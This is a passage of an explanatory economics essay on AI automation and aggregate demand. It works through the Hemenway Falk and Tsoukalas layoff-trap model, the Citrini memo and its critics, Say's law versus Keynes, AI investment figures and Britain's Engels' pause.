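Radiology shows how partial automation can leave jobs intact. Garicano told Mounk that radiologists spend only about 30 percent of their time looking at scans. If AI took over all of that work, each radiologist could handle about 43 percent more cases (1 ÷ 0.7), so demand would have to grow by that much to keep everyone employed. Garicano thinks it could grow much more, because people might have their whole bodies scanned every year or every six months. So far, both the number of radiologists and their salaries are rising.

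Garicano also noted that the amount of work for translators had not dropped. Mounk doubted that this would last, since publishers may be keeping human translators for fear of complaints from authors and customers. Garicano agreed that translators would not exist in their current form indefinitely.

### Where customers spend what they save

Even when lower prices do not bring in enough sales to save jobs in an industry, they can leave its customers with money left over. In the first table, with an elasticity of 0.5, buyers spend 18 percent less on the product than before. If they spend the difference elsewhere, other firms need more staff.

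The journalist Josh Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, used this point against the Citrini memo. In the memo, AI makes it easy to launch delivery apps, and dozens of new ones ruin the delivery company DoorDash by passing nearly the whole fee on to drivers. Barro replied that DoorDash's lost margins must go to diners as lower prices, drivers as higher pay or restaurants as profit, and that whoever gains can spend the money. He also imagined two married nurses who keep their jobs and save on insurance, travel and the commission when they buy a house. They might then renovate their home or send their children to summer camp for longer. This spending supports jobs that people easily overlook because they have no visible connection to AI.

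Suppose delivery platforms lose $100 million a year in this way. Their staff and shareholders have $100 million less, and diners, drivers and restaurants have $100 million more. If the losers would have spent 60 cents of each dollar and the winners spend 80, consumption rises by $20 million. But when a firm replaces its staff and keeps its prices the same, its customers save nothing and the money goes to its owners, who spend less of it. How much of its savings a firm passes on to customers therefore affects total spending as well as jobs in its industry.

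Barro finds the memo inconsistent because in it AI saves customers so much money that they cannot resist it, yet a few AI firms take nearly all the gains. Both can be true if competition is weak. If a job normally costs customers $100 and a seller's AI does it for $10, the seller can charge $80, attract every customer and keep $70. New competitors would push that price down, so Barro's argument is strongest in markets as easy to enter as the memo's delivery market.

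If every industry passed on its savings in full, the same total spending would be enough to buy everything the economy produced. In the earlier example of a hundred workers, 1,000 units at $10 become 1,250 at $8, and revenue stays at $10,000. But an industry with elastic demand takes in more money when its prices fall. Unless total spending grows, the extra money comes out of other industries' sales, so more work for programmers can mean less work for people in those industries.

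People also spend what they save from lower prices on things that did not exist before. Imas, whose model of a shrinking economy assumes that people eventually have enough, cites air conditioning, international travel and video games as wants that earlier generations never imagined. Future ones might include AI companions and treatments to extend life. Such products keep money circulating, but they create jobs only to the extent that people help make them, and an AI companion may need few workers.

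When AI can finish tasks alone, new work keeps appearing only if AI's work on a new task is worth more than the task costs to prepare, according to the model in Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025). Preparation means turning a vague need into a clear task, supplying the data and checking the result. Suppose AI's work on a task is worth $80 on average. If preparation costs $30, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until computing power runs short, and people's time is then valuable because it saves computing. If preparation costs $90, nobody creates new tasks, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs once there is more computing power than the existing tasks can use. Even at $30, the model guarantees only that wages stay above zero, so they could be low.

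Replying to Garicano on New Savanna, the economist Arnold Kling wrote that productivity in food and manufactured goods has grown faster than demand, so spending and workers have moved to health care and education, where demand has grown faster than productivity. AI could break this pattern by making health care and education much more productive too, though Kling expects that to take at least two or three decades.

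Garicano accepts that workers need time to move into new jobs. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Garicano imagined that AI made medical and legal services free. Patients and clients would be better off at once, but that part of GDP would disappear, and a neurosurgeon who had to become a plumber would lose the value of years of training. Many such people might be unemployed for a long time. In the conversation with Mounk, Garicano compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when wages stagnated or fell from about 1790 to 1840, longer than most people's working lives.

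## Why firms keep cutting jobs even when all of them lose customers

Lower prices do not always win back the sales lost to layoffs. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas explain why firms keep replacing workers even when they can see that doing so shrinks their own market. A firm that replaces a worker keeps everything it saves on wages but loses only a small part of what the worker used to spend, because most of that money went to other firms. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality, and the sales those other firms lose are a demand externality.

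### One firm's choice

The model, in its June 2026 version, describes a sector of N identical firms. Each has the same number of tasks, and people do all of them until AI arrives. A person costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves

s = w − c

The displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage from a new job, benefits or other sources. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's own products, so for each automated task the sector loses sales of

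ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

All firms produce the same amount and sell it at the same price, so each gets an equal share of the sector's revenue. A firm that automates a task therefore loses only ℓ ÷ N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

Firms also pay to fit AI into their work, and they start with the easiest tasks. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, the next one costs kα to integrate. The gain from automating one more task is then s − ℓ/N − kα, and the firm stops when this reaches zero. If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss ℓ. This gives three formulas:

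each firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

joint optimum = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ k

Shares cannot go below zero or above 100 percent, so the formula for the gap holds only when both results lie in between.

A monopolist has no rivals to push the loss onto, so the gap is zero when N = 1. The gap grows with the number of firms, although economists usually expect competition to make firms behave better. By this reasoning, the problem is worst in trades with many small competitors, such as customer support, and mildest where one company dominates.

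### Seven firms

Suppose a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so each automated task saves $70 before integration costs. Displaced workers recover $30 of every $100 in lost wages and would have spent half of the other $70 on the sector's products, so the sector loses $35 in sales per task. With seven firms, each loses $5 of those sales. If k is $100, integrating the first task costs almost nothing and integrating the last costs $100. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the same values, scaled to a wage of 1.

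Each firm automates (70 − 5) ÷ 100 = 65 percent of its tasks, but their combined profit would be highest if each automated (70 − 35) ÷ 100 = 35 percent. The table uses the formula (s − ℓ)α − kα²/2 for the change in profit per task when all firms automate the same share α.

| Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 |
| 35% (joint optimum) | +$6.10 | $75.50 |
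| 65% (seven firms) | +$1.60 | $54.50 |
| 70% (very many firms) | $0 | $51 |

The seven firms gain about 0.016 of a wage per task, nearly three-quarters less than the 0.061 they could have gained. Workers lose 45 percent of their income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that over-automation harms owners and workers alike, which is true compared with the joint optimum. Compared with no automation, however, owners in this example gain a little and only workers lose.

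The owners' gain depends on how much of their wages displaced workers recover. If workers recovered 20 percent instead of 30, each firm would automate about 64 percent of its tasks and earn $1.40 less per task than before AI arrived. In general, all firms end up worse off than before AI when ℓ(2 − 1/N) is greater than s.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs as the sign of a demand externality. That test is hard to apply. In the example, firms automate nearly twice as much as they should and their profits still rise, so strong American profits in 2026 do not refute the model. Falling profits would not confirm it either, because competitors that all cut their costs often end up cutting their prices too.

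### When AI costs nothing to integrate

If k is zero, a firm that gains from automating one task gains from automating them all. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that every firm then replaces its whole workforce. They also show that this can leave every firm poorer, but only if the saving per task is smaller than the lost sales per task.

Suppose AI does a task for $60 that a worker did for $100, and displaced workers recover none of their lost wages. They used to spend half their wages in the sector, so it loses $50 in sales for each automated task. Each of the seven firms bears about $7 of that loss, so a firm that automates a task saves $40 and comes out about $33 ahead, whatever the others do. But when all seven automate a task, each saves $40 and loses $50 in sales. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does best individually by making a choice that leaves them all worse off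 when they all make it.

The trap depends on AI being only moderately cheaper than people. If AI costs $30 per task and displaced workers again recover nothing, the $70 saving exceeds the lost $50, and every firm gains by automating everything. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that when AI can do nearly all work cheaply, full automation maximises owners' joint profit, and the remaining problem is that workers have lost their wages. The prediction that firms will ruin themselves by automating therefore applies to a transition in which AI is mediocre or expensive, and it weakens as AI gets cheaper.

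### Why foresight and agreements fail

Every firm in the model knows exactly how much demand the layoffs will destroy. This doesn't change its decision, because it cannot change what its rivals do, and it loses sales through their layoffs whether or not it automates. The next table shows what one of the seven firms with k = $100 earns per task, compared with no automation.

| | Its six rivals automate 35% | Its six rivals automate 65% |
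|---|---|---|
| It automates 35% | +$6.10 | −$2.90 |
| It automates 65% | +$10.60 | +$1.60 |

Whatever the other six firms do, the firm earns $4.50 more by automating 65 percent. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. A firm that holds back alone still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs, but it doesn't get the savings that would make up for the loss.

An agreement among all seven firms would raise every firm's profit, but each would gain by breaking it. Smaller groups have the same problem. If four of the seven agreed to maximise their combined profit, which they would do at 50 percent, each member would gain $2.75 per task. The three firms outside would each gain $4.60, because they would benefit from the members' restraint without holding back themselves. A member who left would gain about $3.10, even if the remaining three adjusted their plans.

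Firms could sign a binding contract to limit job cuts, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is impractical. Rivals cannot see how much of a firm's work AI does. They also cannot punish a cheat effectively, since a firm that has dismantled a department will not rebuild it. A merger would work, because the merged firm would bear its former rivals' losses, but it would also raise worries about monopoly. Bargaining between a firm and its own staff would not solve the problem, because the lost sales that the firm ignores are other companies' sales.

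John Ganz, writing in Unpopular Front, sees this as an example of Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which rivalry forces firms to damage the system they all depend on. He also cites the economist James Crotty, who argued that firms often make huge investments mainly because they fear what will happen if a competitor invests first. Such firms would hold back if their rivals did. But in the basic model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, firms would automate just as much even if they knew that every rival would hold back, so they are not acting out of fear.

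Whether firms would respond when others hold back from cutting jobs depends on how AI changes their costs. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) studies law offices, design studios and similar firms that all use AI already and are deciding whether to keep their specialists. Specialists let a firm charge more, but their salaries are fixed, while AI fees rise and fall with sales.

Suppose a firm with a team of specialists pays $10 in salaries and a fifth of its sales in AI fees, while a firm without one pays no salaries but two-fifths of its sales in fees. Having a team is more profitable when sales exceed $50. Customers from elsewhere spend $46 at each firm, and each team spends $8 of its $10 locally, spread across all the firms. If every firm keeps its team, each sells $54 and earns $33.20. If every firm automates, each sells $46 and earns $27.60. A firm that then rebuilt its team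 alone would earn only $26.80.

Both outcomes sustain themselves here, so firms keep their teams if they expect others to do so. Banerjee and Wang find that cutting jobs again becomes each firm's best choice, whatever the others do, when workers' spending has too little effect on sales to change which option is cheaper. Their model covers a single region, though, and much of the lost spending goes to an AI supplier and shareholders elsewhere. Less of the money would leave a whole country that makes its own AI.

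### Better AI, lower wages and new firms

Cheaper AI and more productive AI have different effects on the gap between the level of automation each firm chooses and the level that would be best for all the firms together. Cheaper AI increases s, which raises both levels by the same amount, so the gap stays the same until firms reach full automation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that when AI also produces more per task than a person, the gap widens between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly. A firm that automates more than its rivals produces more and so takes a larger share of the sector's revenue. Every firm tries this, but since they are identical, none ends up with a larger share. The jointly best level of automation stays the same, because total revenue depends on what customers have to spend and not on how much the firms produce.

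In the seven-firm example, suppose that other customers spend $143 per task in the sector, on top of the $50 that its own workers spend. If AI produces 20 percent more per task than a person, each firm automates about 89 percent of its tasks instead of 65. It then earns $8.20 less per task than it did without AI, whereas less productive AI had raised its earnings slightly. The price falls by 29 percent, so customers get about 18 percent more goods and spend 16 percent less in total.

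Falling wages slow automation because replacing cheaper workers saves less. If the wage drops from $100 to $80, the saving per task shrinks to $50 and the lost sales to $28. Each firm then automates 46 percent of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 22 percent, so the gap narrows from 30 points to 24. More people keep their jobs, but workers' total income falls slightly, from $54.50 to $54.20 per task. The gap closes completely only when the wage falls about 68 percent, to about $31.60. That is barely above the cost of AI, so no firm gains by automating.

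New firms do not solve the problem either, although the threat of automation can keep them out. Suppose each firm has a single task, which it can automate with no integration cost. Automating the task saves the firm $40 but reduces the sector's sales by $90, a loss that all the firms share equally. With two firms, each would bear $45 of the loss, which is more than it saves, so neither automates. With three, each bears only $30, so all three automate. If outside customers spend $300 in the sector, two firms earn $150 each, while three would earn $100 each without automation but only $50 with it. A third firm that has to spend $90 to set up therefore stays out, and the two existing firms keep their high profits without replacing any workers. If setting up costs $40, the third firm enters, and all three replace workers with AI.

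The example so far assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent 40 percent of them there, each firm would automate about 62 percent of its tasks instead of 65. A firm's layoffs reduce its rivals' profits, and the rivals' owners would have spent some of those profits on the firm's products, so the firm bears slightly more of the damage it does. It behaves as if it were one of 4.6 firms instead of seven. The joint optimum remains 35 percent. Leaving integration costs aside, owners would have to spend half (ℓ ÷ s) of what they save through automation on the sector's products to stop its sales from falling.

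### One sector and the whole economy

The gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly depends heavily on what counts as a sector. An industry's own workers seldom spend half their income on what that industry makes. If they spend 5 percent, and nothing else in the example changes, each firm automates 69.5 percent of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 66.5 percent. Competitors within an ordinary industry would gain almost nothing from cooperating, because nearly all the lost spending would have gone to other industries.

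Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore argue that a one-sector model understates the problem. Layoffs in each industry reduce sales in all the others, and firms don't take this into account. If the sector is the whole economy, with very many firms and workers who spend 90 percent of their income, each firm automates 70 percent of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 7 percent. But the assumption about owners then becomes much stronger. The owner of a supermarket chain plausibly spends almost nothing extra on groceries when profits rise, but it is far less plausible that owners spend nothing extra on anything.

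Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that wealthy owners buy luxuries or more assets, and that a maker of ordinary goods cannot quickly switch its factories, brands and staff to serving those owners. Like Ford's example of a company selling $50 phones, this explains why mass-market firms may lose sales, but not why sales would fall across the whole economy.

The hardest objection is that when income moves to people who save more, interest rates tend to fall, which encourages firms and households to borrow and spend what the owners save. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that, without other obstacles, this would make up for the lost demand and there would be no case for a corrective tax. They argue that demand is still lost if interest rates are near zero and cannot fall far enough, or if displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. Their model has no interest rate, so this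 is a separate argument and not a result of the model. Fornaro and Wolf's model includes an interest rate, which is why its central bank can prevent a slump.

*Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) models an economy in which one sector adopts AI and another does not. In the model, AI reduces the demand for labour in the short run, whether it makes workers more productive or replaces them. Employers rarely cut pay, so people lose their jobs unless the central bank supports spending, but it can't direct that support to the sector that needs it.

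### One period

Firms in the model decide once, and the model ends after they sell their products. This matters most for the integration cost. In the seven-firm example, a firm pays at most $65 to integrate a task, because automating the task saves $70 only once and costs the firm $5 in sales. A real firm would pay once to install the system and then save wages for years. If the $70 saving and the $35 in sales lost across all seven firms recur for three years while k stays at $100, each firm automates everything. So would a group that maximised joint profit, because 3 × ($70 − $35) = $105 exceeds $100. Firms then no longer automate more than is best for them jointly, but workers still lose. If integration is instead a running cost, such as checking the AI's work every year, the original numbers hold.

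Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect displaced workers to recover more of their income over time as they retrain and new occupations appear, which would narrow the gap. But Imas describes a model by Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which automation can lead people to save less, so the economy runs down its capital and output falls. The cause there is a shortage of machines rather than a shortage of customers.

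### Joint profit as a yardstick

In the model, "too much" automation means more than would maximise the firms' combined profit, a standard that gives no weight to workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose it to make their case harder to prove, and they show that giving any weight to workers' income lowers the best rate of automation below 35 percent.

It also gives no weight to customers. Output in the basic version does not fall, so when workers spend a dollar less, the same goods sell for a dollar less, and whoever buys them saves what the firms lose. Much of what looks like waste when only the firms' losses are counted is therefore a transfer to customers. Where AI produces more per task, customers also gain extra goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure, which adds up money incomes, misses this gain.

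Firms still automate too much when customers are included in the calculation. When a firm replaces a worker, the economy gains whatever that person produces in a new job and gives up what the AI costs to run. In the seven-firm example, if all the recovered income comes from new jobs, the displaced worker produces $30 and the AI costs $30. Nothing is left to pay for integration, so the best rate of automation by this measure is zero. If displaced workers found jobs paying $80, the economy would gain $50 per task before integration costs and the best rate would be 50 percent, but each firm would still choose about 69 percent. The calculation puts no value on free time and assumes that the price of AI reflects what it costs to provide. The waste here comes from idle or badly used labour, and a monopolist would cause it too, because a firm saves more on wages than the economy gains by freeing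 the worker.

### When displaced workers find better jobs

Firms automate too little instead of too much if displaced workers end up earning more than before (η > 1). If workers earn $120 after losing a $100 job, for example, the sector gains $10 in sales for every task that a firm automates, but that firm receives only a seventh of the gain. As before, each firm ignores the effect on other firms' sales, so it automates about 71 percent of its tasks when 80 percent would maximise joint profit.

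Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think workers displaced by AI could move into better-paid jobs, since building data centres and power plants creates skilled work, but they consider this unlikely on past evidence. Jacobson and colleagues (1993) found that American workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. Past waves of automation eventually led to better-paid work, but often for other people, and displaced workers' spending depends on what they themselves earn next.

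New jobs may also become harder to find as more firms automate, either because more people compete for the same vacancies or because each firm's use of AI erodes the abilities of the workers it later dismisses. In the model in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), both causes give the same results if all firms are alike, but eroded abilities reduce demand more if some firms automate more than others. Either way, a smaller η raises ℓ and widens the gap.

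### Workers who cannot borrow

Firms can automate too much even if their sales never fall. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) start with displaced workers, who need time to move into other jobs and can borrow only a little in the meantime. Automation lowers these workers' income immediately, while much of the gain in output comes later.

Suppose that automating this year instead of next costs a group of workers $100 now and brings them $110 next year. A firm that can borrow at 5 percent counts that as a gain, because $110 next year is worth about $105 today. A family that has run down its savings and is behind on the rent might need $120 next year to make up for losing $100 now. The firm uses the market interest rate and ignores the family's situation. Beraja and Zorzi trace excessive automation to this difference in how firms and displaced workers value present and future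 income.

In a simulation of Beraja and Zorzi's model, the best policy slows automation considerably and raises welfare by 4 percent, even if the government does not want to redistribute income. Slowing automation still brings important gains when they add generous social insurance to the model. The 4 percent gain is large, but it is a simulated result, and its size depends on how quickly workers find new jobs and how much they can borrow.

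Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas distinguish their argument from Beraja and Zorzi's in two ways. The demand externality arises only when a firm has competitors, whereas a single firm can cause the harm Beraja and Zorzi describe. Beraja and Zorzi would also slow automation to protect workers, whereas joint restraint in the sector model pays off for the owners alone.

The two arguments also need different evidence. Displaced workers falling behind on rent while total sales hold up would fit Beraja and Zorzi's argument. Evidence for the demand externality would have to show other firms losing customers. A model that finds too much automation does not by itself support either explanation. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), firms choose an automation level of 0.53, although the paper's index of social benefit is highest at zero. That result reflects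 the combined assumptions that automation raises productivity, displaces production workers, makes capital wear out faster and changes the mix of skills.

For the economy as a whole, the two arguments are closer than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest. They write that their externality persists even when everyone can borrow freely. This is true within the sector they model, where money that leaves never comes back. But for the whole economy, their argument requires either that interest rates cannot fall far enough or that displaced workers cannot borrow. Beraja and Zorzi start from the second condition.

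## Where income goes when it is not paid as wages

The money a firm saves on wages always goes to someone, perhaps a shareholder, a supplier or a customer who pays a lower price, and that person may spend, invest or lend it. The version of the argument that AI could push production ahead of demand that attracted the most attention in 2026 left this out, and its critics focused on the omission.

### The Citrini memo

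Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, published on 22 February 2026, is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. Citrini describes it in the preface as "a scenario, not a prediction". When the memo opens, American unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

In the memo's scenario, coding tools let companies write software they used to rent. Software firms lose sales, dismiss staff and spend the savings on AI, and other employers of office workers do the same. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and newcomers like her push down pay for people already doing such work. High earners live on their savings at first, so spending takes two or three quarters to fall. Then lenders to software companies lose money, and investors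 begin to doubt the $13 trillion of American mortgages, which depend on borrowers keeping their salaries. The labour share falls from 56 percent of GDP in 2024, by the memo's estimate, to 46 percent.

Citrini Research calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Its example is a cluster of computers in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 Manhattan office workers but buys no consumer goods.

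On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 1.7 percent. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) attributed the fall to the memo but said uncertainty about tariffs had also played a part. Small (2026) reported in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9 percent and IBM lost 13 percent. But Smith (2026) pointed out in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that IBM fell because the AI company Anthropic had announced that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language. Smith doubted that professional analysts could learn anything new from a story about the companies in it, and suspected that traders had panicked together.

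The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll of finance experts on whether an AI-driven surge in productivity would substantially reduce the value of firms with many office workers. Weighted by confidence, 61 percent were uncertain, 29 percent disagreed and 10 percent agreed. One of the experts, Anil Kashyap, thought the memo assumed large organisations could change far faster than they can.

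In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Workers lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the company keeps the other $15 million unless competition forces it to cut prices. Suppose again that workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 20. Workers then spend $27 million less and owners $3 million more. Even if the AI suppliers spend their whole $15 million on chips, electricity and staff, total spending falls by $9 million. Workers used to save $3 million of the lost wages, and owners now save $12 million, so demand holds up only if somebody borrows the additional $9 million and spends it.

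### Say's law and Keynes's objection

Albrecht objects that Ghost GDP cannot exist, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. If the labour share falls from 56 to 46 percent, owners of capital receive those ten points. They spend some of this income on consumption, and the rest finances investment.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, reports a similar objection from Robert Armstrong, a Financial Times columnist, who argues that if AI produces far more, consumption, investment or some other kind of spending must have risen too. Flight, writing for Citadel Securities (2026) in reply to the memo, treats AI as a positive supply shock, a change that lowers costs and raises potential output. Either prices fall, which increases purchasing power, or profit margins widen, which gives firms more money to invest.

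In the Marginal Revolution post *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that AGI would not cause a shortage of demand. Rapidly falling prices might tempt people to hold on to their money, but he expects the new goods and services to be so attractive that people spend it anyway. Falling prices also make existing savings worth more (the Pigou effect). Cowen adds that AI's owners cannot earn billions unless most people can afford a good deal of what AI produces. After that, he writes, "Say's Law holds", meaning that supply creates its own demand.

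Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, holds that producing something always creates enough income to buy it. A baker who sells $100 of bread has $100 to spend. Saving the money doesn't change this if the baker lends it to a miller who buys a new grindstone. By this reasoning, an economy can make too much bread but not too much of everything.

Keynes objected in the 1930s that the people who save are often different from the people who invest, and nothing guarantees that their plans will match. Suppose an economy produces 100, households spend 80 cents of each dollar they earn, and firms plan to spend 10 on new machines. Total spending is 90, so goods worth 10 stay on the shelves. Firms cut production, incomes fall, and households spend and save less. The decline stops when households save only as much as firms invest:

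output = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50

At that point, households earn 50, spend 40 and save 10. Every dollar of output is still somebody's income, as it was at 100. Because this accounting identity, which Albrecht and Flight rely on, holds at both levels, it cannot show which one an economy will reach. It does rule out output that keeps rising while every kind of spending falls.

The memo does not quite depend on that idea. Its GDP grows while AI investment is booming, then falls in real terms for two consecutive quarters once consumers cut back. Albrecht finds it contradictory that consumption should collapse while investment booms. But the memo's large technology companies spend $150 to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, which is about the rate that Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects for 2026, when he puts spending by five such companies at more than $800 billion.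 Investment that stays high without growing can't offset a new fall in consumption.

In the memo, employers pay for AI with money that used to go to wages, which also answers Cowen's question about where AI's revenue comes from. They can do this for a while even as consumers buy less. The Pigou effect doesn't help everyone either. Falling prices benefit people with money in the bank, but people with mortgages find their debt harder to repay if wages fall too.

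Still, the memo doesn't explain why owners' savings would lie idle. Smith complains that it contains no explicit model of the economy, so readers can't tell what causes the crash. According to Flight, a lasting slump would require much faster adoption of AI, machines replacing nearly all workers, hardly any new investment, no help from governments and unlimited computing power. He thinks unlimited computing power is especially unlikely, because widespread automation would make computing more expensive until people were again cheaper at some tasks. A temporary shortfall in demand requires much less. In the example above, output halved without any automation because households wanted to save more than firms wanted to invest.

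### What owners spend

Owners who receive more income can consume, invest or lend it. Their consumption has recently depended heavily on the stock market. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute argues that hopes for AI have raised share prices and that shareholders spend some of the gain.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) measures how much this matters by using the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model to compare the actual economy with a simulated one that had no AI boom. The economist Jason Furman estimated that the boom made GDP about 0.6 percent larger in the third quarter of 2026 and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. Data centre construction and higher share prices each accounted for about half of the GDP gain.

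Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If their gains vanished and the building stopped as well, growth in the Fed's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. But Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to produce small effects, partly because its equations reflect calm periods, and that it handles the financial system poorly. The crash in the memo spreads through the financial system, so the simulation is weak evidence against that scenario.

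### How much AI investment adds to demand

Building data centres and filling them with equipment now takes about 2.5 percent of American GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Some of this spending would have happened anyway. Furman counts only the part above the 2015 to 2022 trend, and that part reached 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

Most of that money goes abroad. Furman assumes that the United States imports about 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction, or 75 percent of the total. So of the 1.3 percent of GDP spent, about 1 percentage point goes to foreign manufacturers, and only the rest creates demand for American output. That is why a very large building programme has raised GDP by only 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points.

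Imports do not reduce demand in the world as a whole, because they are other countries' exports. Spending on them pays chipmakers' staff in places such as Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies prosper in the memo while America's declines. Sismondi and Ford worried about a single world market, so their version of the argument counts all the spending, including imports. For American workers, the part spent at home matters most.

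Van Nieuwerburgh expects the spending to grow and to total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications took in their booms. In 2026, for the first time, the five big technology companies are on course to spend more on equipment and buildings than their businesses bring in. They cover the difference with leases, joint ventures and private loans, so they are borrowing other people's savings and spending them, as Say's law requires.

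The memo's fall in the labour share would move ten percent of national income from workers to owners. If workers spend 70 cents more of each dollar than owners do, consumption falls by 7 percent of national income, which borrowing and spending elsewhere would have to replace. With the narrower gap of 30 cents, it falls by 3 percent. Investment of 3.6 percent of GDP could replace all of the smaller loss and about half of the larger one, but only if all of it were new and American firms made the equipment. If foreign firms supply three-quarters of it, the domestic part is 0.9 percent of GDP.

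So far, the United States has had no such shortfall in demand. Furman notes that the investment boom arrived when the Federal Reserve already considered the economy to be at full employment, with inflation above its target. In his simulation, the Fed therefore raises interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Actual private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, factory construction fell by 22 percent and office construction by 13 percent, adjusted for building costs. Data centres may have displaced some of this work, but the figures alone don't prove it.

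AI's effects on demand have also come before most of its effects on work. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that data centre investment had climbed sharply while AI's effects on jobs and productivity were still small. An economy can therefore look healthy while data centres are being built and weaken later, if the building ends just as automation starts to reduce wages. Armstrong argues that the builders' investment pays off only if people eventually consume what AI helps to produce, so it cannot replace consumption indefinitely.

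### Lending to households

Owners can also lend their savings to people who want to spend more than they earn. *Indebted Demand* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2021) argues that this happened in the United States as inequality grew. Between 1982 and 2007, the richest 1 percent financed 30 percent of the increase in the net debt of the poorest 90 percent. Since 1980, combined household and government debt has grown by almost 100 percentage points of GDP.

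Lending keeps up demand for a time and then reduces it. Suppose families who spend everything they receive lose $100 a year in wages to owners, who spend 20 cents of each dollar. If the families can't borrow, total spending falls by $80 a year. If they borrow $100 a year from the owners, they can go on buying much as before. After ten years they owe $1,000, and at 5 percent they pay $50 a year in interest. Once they stop borrowing, they have $150 a year less to spend than at the start, while the owners have $150 more and spend $30 of it. Total spending is then $120 a year lower than at the start, compared with $80 lower if nobody had lent anything.

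Mian and colleagues call this weakness indebted demand. In their model, debt lowers the natural interest rate, the real rate at which total spending is just enough to employ everyone who wants work. The rich receive more in interest and save much of it, so rates must fall to persuade others to spend. Lower rates encourage more borrowing, which moves still more income to the rich as interest. This fits the past four decades, when debt rose and real returns on financial assets fell by 3 to 5 percentage points, but ageing populations and other causes could also have lowered returns.

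This channel probably works less well when automation is the reason people need money. Lenders care about future income, and someone whose occupation is disappearing is a poor risk, as the mortgage lenders in the memo discover. People who still have secure jobs would have to take on most of the additional debt.

### Britain's long wait for higher wages

Britain's Industrial Revolution offers an example of owners investing their gains on a large scale while workers waited. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, named the episode after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Allen compared growth in output per worker with growth in the real wage, which is pay adjusted for prices:

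| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Over the first period, capital's share of national income roughly doubled, from 20 percent to about 40. The yearly return on capital, before allowing for wear, rose from around 10 percent to more than 20 by the middle of the century. Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and therefore very profitable. Owners saved much of their profits and used the savings to buy more machines. Once there was enough capital to put the new technology to full use, wages began to rise with productivity.

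Between 1800 and 1830, when the famous inventions spread, real wages did not grow, and additional capital contributed only 0.13 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Between 1830 and 1860, that contribution nearly tripled to 0.37 points, and real wages grew by 0.86 percent a year.

Allen's account has critics, including the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than the quantity of goods workers could afford, but finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Workers' pay roughly kept up with productivity when measured in the prices of what they made, but not in the prices of what they bought. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of machines sharply cutting labour's share "must look elsewhere". In Allen's own figures, the labour share falls by only five percentage points between 1801 and 1841 in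 the prices of the time, compared with about ten points between the late eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries in constant prices.

On either account, workers' purchasing power trailed output for decades, and the economy still grew because investment and other spending absorbed the additional output. Those decades resemble growth without jobs more than a demand shortfall, except that pay failed to grow rather than employment.

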